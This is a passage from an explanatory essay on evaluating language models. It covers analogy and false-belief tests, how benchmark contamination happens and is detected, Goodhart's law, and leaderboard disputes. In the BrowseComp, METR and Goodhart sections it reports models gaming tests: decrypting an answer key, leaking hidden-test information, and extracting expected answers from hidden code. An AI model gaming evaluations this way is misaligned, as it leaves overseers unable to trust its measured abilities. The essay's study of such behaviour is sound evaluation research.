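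Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that GPT-4's answers depended on the order of the options in Webb's story tests. The task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 got 16 out of 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 11 when it came second.

### Whether the models failed at analogy or at counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To move one or two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find a letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

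GPT-4 used code to look up the positions of letters in a shuffled alphabet. In one puzzle, "qahv" changed to "qahm", and the code showed that "v" was at position 15 and "m" at position 17. GPT-4 worked out that the last letter had moved two places and applied the same rule to the next string. With code, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the roughly 200 people who took the test, but it did much worse without code.

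Hodel and West had already published the puzzles, so GPT-4 might have seen them before. Webb and colleagues checked this by making up another alphabet, and GPT-4 did about equally well. Its errors were also somewhat like people's. GPT-4 followed a valid alternative rule in 46% of its errors, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. For example, when "xklyw" changes to "xylkw", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

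This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in a puzzle it had never seen. It's weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The researchers instructed the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped by itself. Lewis and Mitchell's models could also usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so they had at least part of the skill they supposedly lacked. The counting explanation doesn't obviously cover the digit grids either, since moving a blank doesn't require counting through an unfamiliar list.

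No one seems to have published a repeat of the shuffled-alphabet test with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which Lewis and Mitchell left to future work. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes later tests by Musker and colleagues, in which Claude 3 matched people on one analogy task but GPT-4 and a large Llama model didn't. The models covered by *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scored between 83% and 91% on a different set of analogy questions, but those questions hadn't been altered to make a familiar answer wrong. Reasoning models can write out an alphabet and count along it, so they probably find shuffled letters much easier than GPT-4 did, though this is a guess.

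### Other explanations of a drop

A change that seems trivial to a researcher can add what Hu and colleagues call an auxiliary demand, something a solver must do that isn't the ability under test. To pass the clear-bag story, a model has to know what "transparent" means and connect it with what Sam can see. Similarly, some children fail the standard false-belief task but pass versions with fewer demands. Hu and colleagues recommend control questions that test the extra demand by itself, much as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter.

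The kind of mistake helps to separate these explanations. If an altered item is merely confusing, answers should become more random, and accuracy on a two-option question should fall towards 50%. GPT-4's accuracy on the clear container was 20%, so something was biasing its answers towards the label. The cause could have been a memorised pattern or the missing step that Pi and colleagues identified, which would also leave the label as the only clue.

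A model might also treat the word "transparent" as a typing error. Chatbots have to correct for typos in users' requests, and if nearly every story of this type has an opaque container, "transparent" could look like a mistake. Pi and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because GPT-4 did no better when the story included an extra clause stating that anyone could see inside, which would be hard to mistake for a typo.

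Written stories can mislead in the opposite way, by making a detail seem too important. Hu and colleagues imagine a clear-bag story with the added detail that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Someone watching the scene would give this no thought, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

People fall for familiar patterns too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" although they know it was Noah, and nobody concludes that they don't know the story. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that critics are much more forgiving of such lapses in people than in models, and that a failed test may mean only that the test didn't bring out an ability the model has. They recommend asking each question several times and in several wordings, and recording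 how confident the model was. Subtracting the drop in human scores from the model's drop corrects for part of the double standard, but the correction depends on people paying attention, since careless participants would make the altered version look harder than it is. Lewis and Mitchell included two questions to catch careless participants, and rejected four of the 263.

Interpreting a model's later success takes as much care as interpreting its earlier failure. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which developers train a model on the examples it got wrong. They compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever the machine fails, someone adds the missing answer, so it can answer more of the questions people ask without ever learning to multiply. Ullman's stories and their correct answers have been public since February 2023, so a new model that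 passes them may have learned only those stories.

Because De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories, a model could not answer them by recalling Ullman's text, but it could still have practised the same eight kinds of change. This might teach it to look out for transparent containers and helpful friends without preparing it for a change that nobody had published. Claude's mistake about the flower suggests that any such practice was not thorough, because Ullman had published the change from "in" to "on" nearly three years earlier.

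## How published questions leak into training, and how leaks are detected

Researchers usually publish their test items so that others can check the work, as Ullman did with his altered stories. Developers who train a model on internet text may then include those items by accident. This contamination lets a model score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

### From publication to a model

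Suppose a research group writes 500 new false-belief stories. The group uploads them with an answer key to GitHub or Hugging Face, two websites where researchers share code and data, and prints a few in a paper. Other researchers quote some of the stories in their own papers. Someone posts one on a forum because a chatbot got it wrong, and the replies explain the right answer. Developers who collect web pages for training data can pick up all these copies.

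Published questions can also leak in reworded form. Developers often use one language model to write training material for another, and a model that has learned a published question may write something very close to it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5 and found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test.

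Some items are in the training data before the benchmark exists, because designers take them from professional exams or, as with *CogToM*, from old psychology studies that people have quoted and discussed for decades. A developer who excluded the benchmark's own files would still collect these older copies.

A model with web search can also find the answers during the test, even if it has never trained on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, search systems from 2025 found a repository containing the answers for about 3% of the questions. In one case, a system used the answer it had found instead of its own calculation.

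Leaks are common. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) covers 91 datasets and lists 432 cases of contamination, 317 of which involve test sets. But it counts any overlap above zero as a case, so these figures don't show how much the leaks affected any model's score.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Let c be the share of a test's items that have leaked, m the model's accuracy on those items, and p its accuracy on the rest. The score is then

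S = cm + (1 − c)p.

If 30% of the items have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those and 55% of the others right, its score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.67, which is 12 points above its accuracy on unseen items. In general, if a fraction c of the items has leaked, and the model's accuracy is m on those and p on the others, its score S is inflated by S − p = c(m − p), provided that the leaked items are otherwise no easier than the rest.

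The same leak helps a strong model much less. A model that answers 90% of unseen items and 97% of leaked ones correctly would score 92%, a gain of two points. The true gap between these two models is 35 points, but their published scores would differ by 25.

Testers rarely know c or m. Finding c requires searching the training data, which most developers keep secret, and a search can miss reworded copies. Finding m requires knowing which items leaked. Outsiders normally see only S, and a model that answers 67% of the items correctly without help from leaked items would also score 67%.

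Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning test. It later corrected its *System Card* (2025) to say that it had also trained the model on the public test puzzles. The scores Anthropic now reports come from a separate set of puzzles that the model wasn't trained on.

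In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured m and p by deliberately leaking questions. They trained small models from scratch and inserted questions and answers from seven benchmarks into the training text, some four times and others up to 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions for comparison.

| Model size | No copies (p) | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
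|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

With 144 copies, the larger model's figures are close to the invented ones above. Just four copies raised the larger model's score by 16 points and the smaller one's by six, so m depends on the size of the model and on how often the item appears. However, these models had fairly short training runs, and the effect of a leak changes considerably when training continues.

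### Searching the training data

The simplest check looks for stretches of text that appear in both the training data and the test. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as an overlap for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. This check is quick, but it can produce false positives. For example, two different algebra questions may match just because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

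Rewording causes the opposite error. One GSM8K problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword it, changing "lay" to "produce" and "breakfast" to "morning meal". A search for ten matching words in a row finds nothing, although the numbers and the answer are the same.

A better search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for texts with similar lists. It can catch many rewordings, but someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and two different questions about American history may be as close as two versions of the same question. Yang and colleagues therefore use this method only to find the nearest candidates, and have a strong language model judge whether each one is a copy. They report that this works much better. It still requires the training data, so outsiders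 can't use it on most commercial models.

Some benchmark makers add a marker string, also called a canary string, to every file. This is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, so developers can discard any document that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a marked file. The method depends on developers filtering for the string and on people copying it along with the item. Someone who quotes a false-belief story on a forum is unlikely to include the string, and a reworded copy won't have it either.

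### Questioning the model

A tester who can't see the training data can give a model the first half of an item and check whether it supplies the rest word for word. If the model reproduces a long stretch of unusual text exactly, that is strong evidence of a leak. Failure to do so is much weaker evidence that there was no leak, because the model may have retained the answer but not the wording. An exact completion can also mislead if the text is predictable. A model trained on thousands of versions of the Sally-Anne story could probably complete a new one.

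Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a subtler test. A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and usually that order is arbitrary. A model that has never trained on the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other, whereas a model that has trained on it may have learned which item comes next. The researchers split the file into blocks and calculate for each block

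s = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled order),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of the block in that order. If s is above zero by more than chance would explain, the model has probably trained on the file. An advantage of this method is that the tester can set the rate of false alarms in advance.

Oren and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after planting ten test sets in its training data. The method couldn't detect a set that appeared only once, became reliable at about four copies, and easily detected sets that appeared ten or more times. They then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, but they warn that one such result among so many tests could be due to chance.

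*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applies the same method to multilingual benchmarks and reports contamination in all but one of the models tested. Some benchmarks may have leaked more than others, but the method can also produce false positives when the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance when similar items are next to each other. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of MMLU's 57 files because their test flagged control models that could not have trained on those files.

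The order test has two other limitations. It needs the probabilities behind a model's output, which many companies don't release. It also detects only exact copies of a file, so it would miss a model that had memorised every story from scattered papers and forums, where the stories don't appear in the file's order.

### Why rewording is so hard to catch

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on a reworded copy of MMLU to see how much this could raise its score. The score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4, and a search for overlapping text found nothing. On GSM8K, the same procedure raised the score from 28.7% to 95.3%. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU produced a score of 80.9%. This is an extreme case, since the model went through the MMLU questions 16 times with no other training data mixed in. In ordinary training, a few reworded items would be a tiny fraction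 of the trillions of words.

Newer evidence suggests that such material is nevertheless widespread. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines Olmo 3's published training data and finds material that works much like test samples from major reasoning benchmarks. It argues that this material can raise a benchmark score without an equal gain in general reasoning.

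Reworded items are especially hard to distinguish from new ones in psychology tests. The Sally-Anne story retold with other names and objects could be called a copy of the test or a new story of the same type, and the familiar answer is right either way. A developer who finds no text copied from a theory-of-mind benchmark in the training data has therefore ruled out only the least important way the model could have learned the answers.

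Leaks are even harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on test questions and then received reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The researchers measured how often each detection method rated a leaked item as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One method, which looks for answers that are suspiciously alike, fell from 57% to 53% as the reinforcement learning went on. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning hides the evidence of a leak. However, a method based on verbatim recall stayed at about 55% throughout, so in that case there was little evidence to hide.

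### The GPQA leak

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe a leak of reworded items that they discovered only after publishing their results. Their model, Soofi S, which comes from a German consortium, was trained partly on a collection of reworded questions from 25 benchmarks. The collection was supposed to include only questions that the benchmarks' makers had set aside for training.

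GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, has no training questions. It was released as a single set, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software chose questions by that label, so it took in the test questions, reworded in English and machine-translated into German.

Droste and colleagues tracked the model's scores during training but saw nothing odd. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used part of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period it gained 9 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and 18 on HumanEval, so the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond didn't stand out. People outside the project found the leak by reading the published dataset. In their revised report of July 2026, Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated their averages without them.

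Nobody knows how much the leak added to the score. If every GPQA-Diamond question had leaked, 43.4% would be m, far below the 95% in the invented example, and p would be unknown. Real improvement could account for most of the gain or very little of it. Withdrawing the score was right because nobody could correct it.

Droste and colleagues now check each dataset against its original publication, which deals with their mistake. They also plan to search their training data for text that overlaps their tests, although this would probably have missed the reworded questions. The leak was exposed because they published the data, so the same accident could easily go unnoticed at a company that keeps its data secret.

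### The withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from public software projects. The model receives the report and the code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark, partly because of leaks and partly because of faulty tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how OpenAI looked for both problems.

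To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach each time. This is a much more persistent version of asking a model to complete an item. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the correct repair and might have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check for them.

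Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

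A leak helps a model most on tasks like these, because the model can't work out the missing detail but may remember it. A correct answer is therefore unusually good evidence of a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't describe, and it linked the setting to a particular version of the software.

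OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. Its evidence shows that all three models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not estimate c or compare scores on leaked and unleaked tasks of equal difficulty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice too, citing faulty tasks rather than leaks. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

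If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, a fault that human reviewers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model could also pass by guessing the missing requirements or reproducing them from its training data. A benchmark with few leaks can therefore still give misleading scores, and someone who sees only the total score can't tell which problem is responsible.

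### BrowseComp and answers found during the test

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts by searching the web. Its answer key was online but encrypted, so that an ordinary search wouldn't reveal it. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the key to get the answers.

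The leaked answers had little effect on Claude's published score. Anthropic, which develops Claude, later identified 11 problems that a group of Claude agents had solved by unintended means. When it blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again, the agents still got eight of the 11 right, and their overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

None of the methods for finding leaks in training data would have caught this, because the model got the answers from the web during the test. To catch it, testers have to inspect the record of what the model did. Recognising the test and decrypting its answer key took considerable skill, but BrowseComp scores are supposed to measure a different skill.

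### How much leaks matter

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a new set of problems they wrote to match its style and difficulty. A model's score on GSM1k estimates p, and its score on GSM8K is S, so the difference between them gives the inflation even if c and m are unknown.

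Some models, particularly in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 13% lower on the new problems. The leading GPT and Claude models scored only slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues also found that even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems, so these models had some real ability, though their original scores overstated it.

Leaks probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in drops between models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained their models on similar problems or chose the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, either of which could produce a drop even if no questions had leaked.

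The result for the leading models is good evidence that they could do school arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that leaks don't matter for strong models, because the test was easy for them. A model that gets 95% of unseen problems right can gain at most five percentage points from leaks. Leaks can raise scores more on harder tests. Still, when Anthropic removed the leaked answers from BrowseComp in 2026, Claude solved most of the affected problems anyway, so the pattern isn't limited to school arithmetic.

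Bordt and colleagues found that models forget leaked questions, which is another reason to doubt that leaks matter much. They measured training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, an influential rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They inserted leaked questions into the training of their smallest model between the first and second multiple, then continued with other text. After five more multiples, the model did no better on the leaked questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on unseen ones. Many modern models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

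They also tested OLMo-7B, a larger open model, by inserting four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If each step removes 0.003%, only about 5% of an early adjustment is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. These estimates are rough, since early data can also influence what a model learns later.

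In a larger repeat of the experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting, but questions that had appeared 144 times kept a small, statistically significant advantage. The researchers suspect that the leaked questions happened to be easier than those in the comparison group.

Forgetting only helps if the model trains on enough new text after the leak. The GPQA questions entered Soofi S's training data during its last major phase of training, which left little time to forget them. The same is true of any item that leaks into post-training. Bordt and colleagues used exact copies of questions, so they didn't test whether models forget reworded ones equally fast.

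Copies of questions spread evenly through training also left a stronger trace than copies concentrated at the beginning or the end. A file of new false-belief stories that leaked once, early in pre-training, would therefore probably have little effect on the final score. But people have retold the Sally-Anne story so often that it is likely to recur throughout training.

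## How competition for a published score weakens it

A test can lose its value even if none of its items leak. Developers advertise their scores, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best published result as the main way machine-learning researchers justify a new method. Anyone whose funding or sales depend on a score has a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which may not be to improve the ability the test is meant to measure.

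### Goodhart's law

In 1975, when governments were trying to steer the economy through the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, including school tests. Test scores may be a good guide to what pupils have learned under normal teaching, but they lose that value when raising them becomes the aim of the teaching. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

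*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways competition for a score can weaken it. In the regressional variant, a score reflects ability plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. A developer who releases the highest-scoring of 20 versions of a model has probably picked a good version whose score was also raised by luck.

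In the extremal variant, score and ability are correlated over the usual range but not at the top. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model could score above about 84% only by passing faulty tasks, which takes guesswork or memory more than programming skill.

In the causal variant, the score is linked to quality only through a third factor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training a language model to score highly on that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

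In the adversarial variant, someone actively manipulates the measure. According to the same 2022 paper, its models were too weak to do this, but later ones might. By 2026, testers had caught a model extracting the expected answer from hidden source code.

### What selection does to a score

A calculation shows how large the regressional effect can be. Suppose that models' abilities are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and that the test adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6. The expected ability of a model that scores s is then

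E(ability | s) = 50 + [8² / (8² + 6²)] × (s − 50).

For a score of 75, this gives an expected ability of 50 + 0.64 × 25 = 66, so nine of the 25 points above average are probably luck. There is about a 3% chance that the model's ability is 75 or more. The score is still useful for choosing between models, because a model that scores 80 has a higher expected ability, 69.

Other kinds of error can make even the ranking wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can be associated with lower ability. Suppose 99 models have abilities from 30 to 70 and score within a few points of them. If another model with an ability of 40 finds the answer key and scores 98, one of the weaker models ranks first.

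Repeated entries also bias the best score upward. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 2.8 points too high (1.87 × 1.5). A held-out set doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores and not the questions.

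If the versions differ in ability, choosing the highest scorer also finds a better model. If the standard deviation is 2 points for ability and 1.5 points for measurement error, the best scorer of 20 would be about 4.7 points above average, with about 3.0 points due to ability and 1.7 to luck.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor chooses the better answer. The site assigns each model i a strength πᵢ, so that its chance of beating model j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). It then converts the strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

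Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, but none from academic laboratories. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

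They also found that access to data was unequal, because companies whose models appear more often collect more of the visitors' prompts. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Old prompts help a developer prepare because some are repeated, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

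Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different amounts of such data to find out how much it helps. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with another language model as the judge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
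| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains from training on Chatbot Arena data are specific to the Arena. Its MMLU scores are limited evidence for that, since practice at answering chatbot users might improve a model's help with letters or code without improving the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

In another experiment, they entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

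LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says a policy it published in March 2024 lets any developer test versions privately. It also objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so gains there don't establish gains in the Arena. The criticism is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched the Arena's.

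The two sides disagree most about how much private testing adds to a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls towards zero as new votes arrive.

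The margins of error in the duplicate experiment allow a rough independent check. They were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% margins. The best of 27 identical entries would then score about 21 points too high, well below the simulated gains but about twice LMArena's figure, which assumes more votes than a new entry may have.

LMArena is right that the gap between 1052 and 1069 is within normal error. Identical models with these margins would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But a developer who can enter many versions and choose which one to publish benefits from that error. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply skipped this point. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena now plans to label the score "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new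 votes, which should remove most of the luck.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model performs in long and consequential tasks. A model that sounds thoughtful could therefore do well on the Arena even if it reasons poorly, and collecting new votes wouldn't change that.

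### Three results for one model

Sometimes the score depends on what testers decide to count. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

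METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed information about the hidden tests into intermediate submissions.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
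| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, measures what the model achieves within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards a real skill, but not the one the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

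METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Long horizons were already hard to measure, because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the check was only partly independent.

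### Old image tests that held up

The evidence from older benchmarks is more encouraging. In theory, researchers should not keep using the same test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that choosing the model with the fewest errors on a reused test makes its true error rate look too low. Yet researchers spent almost a decade competing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public sets of labelled pictures.

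Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of both tests to see how much of the progress was real. They took pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the results fitted the line

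new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

where both accuracies are percentages. A 10-point lead on the old test therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new one.

This pattern suggests that repeated use of the tests didn't cause the drop. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because they followed more years of adjustment to the old pictures, but they tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the scores returned almost to their original level. They add that because scores are so sensitive to how people choose the pictures, readers should be cautious about claims of human-level performance.

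### Why rankings survive reuse

A simple attack shows why theorists expected worse. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the leaderboard reports every score. Someone submits 400 sets of random answers, keeps the roughly 200 that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would get about 64% right without any knowledge of the subject, because each score reveals a little about the answer key.

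In 2015, Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Random submissions then reveal almost nothing, since few of them set a record. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), Blum and Hardt thought ordinary researchers behave as if the Ladder were in place, because they mainly respond to convincing improvements.

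*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another explanation. If models make many of the same mistakes, testing 20 of them gives a developer fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. In the earlier example, if the versions shared three-quarters of the error variance, the gain from choosing the best would fall from 2.8 points to 1.4.

Hardt goes further in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, arguing that benchmarks reliably produce rankings but not scores that hold elsewhere. He cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

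Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's tests of language models. One reason is unequal exposure. Another is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks, which creates the same difficulties as combining votes in an election. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads, with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. A weak model C then enters and finishes last on the three tasks A won, but second, between B and A, on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads although neither model has changed.

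Publishing separate results for each task also weakens the Ladder's protection. With a single ranking, a submission reveals something about the test set only when it sets a record, but with ten results it can be the best under one weighting of the tasks and not under another. Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for k submissions grows in proportion to log k. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test size must grow in proportion to √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100.

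They also attacked four benchmarks for language models by submitting programs that sent each question to one of two models at random, then combining the most successful programs. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, and in 95% when it revealed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacks were deliberate and used thousands of submissions, so they don't show how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

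When a test battery presented as a measure of general thinking reports ten separate results, as in DeepMind's framework, an average can't hide a serious weakness. But the separate results also give developers more information to exploit.

### Sapience scores have no agreed outside check

Stable rankings offer little support for claims about sapience, which are rarely about rank. People want to know whether a model understands at all, or whether it understands as well as a person does. Both questions depend on the scores themselves, which changed when researchers remade ImageNet. For instance, the best model's tiny lead over the engineers on *AwarenessBench* could disappear on new items that were slightly harder for the model than for people.

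*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, points out that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People haven't had that training, so a model that beats them on one task may not beat them on another. A ranking could also be correct even if none of the models understood anything. For example, someone could rank several of Block's lookup machines by the number of conversations they had stored.

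If a model's score on a coding benchmark rises, engineers can check the gain by giving the model new bugs and seeing whether the repaired programs run. Criterion validity is psychologists' term for agreement between a score and independent evidence of the same ability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that criterion validity requires a trustworthy outside criterion, and that "general intelligence" may have none that everyone accepts. A criterion for sapience is at least as hard to find, since philosophers disagree about what sapience requires.

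The obvious substitutes also have weaknesses. A second test battery may have the same exposure problems as the first. Human judges may be responding to persuasive writing, as in the Arena, and a model's statements about its own mind may come from its training.

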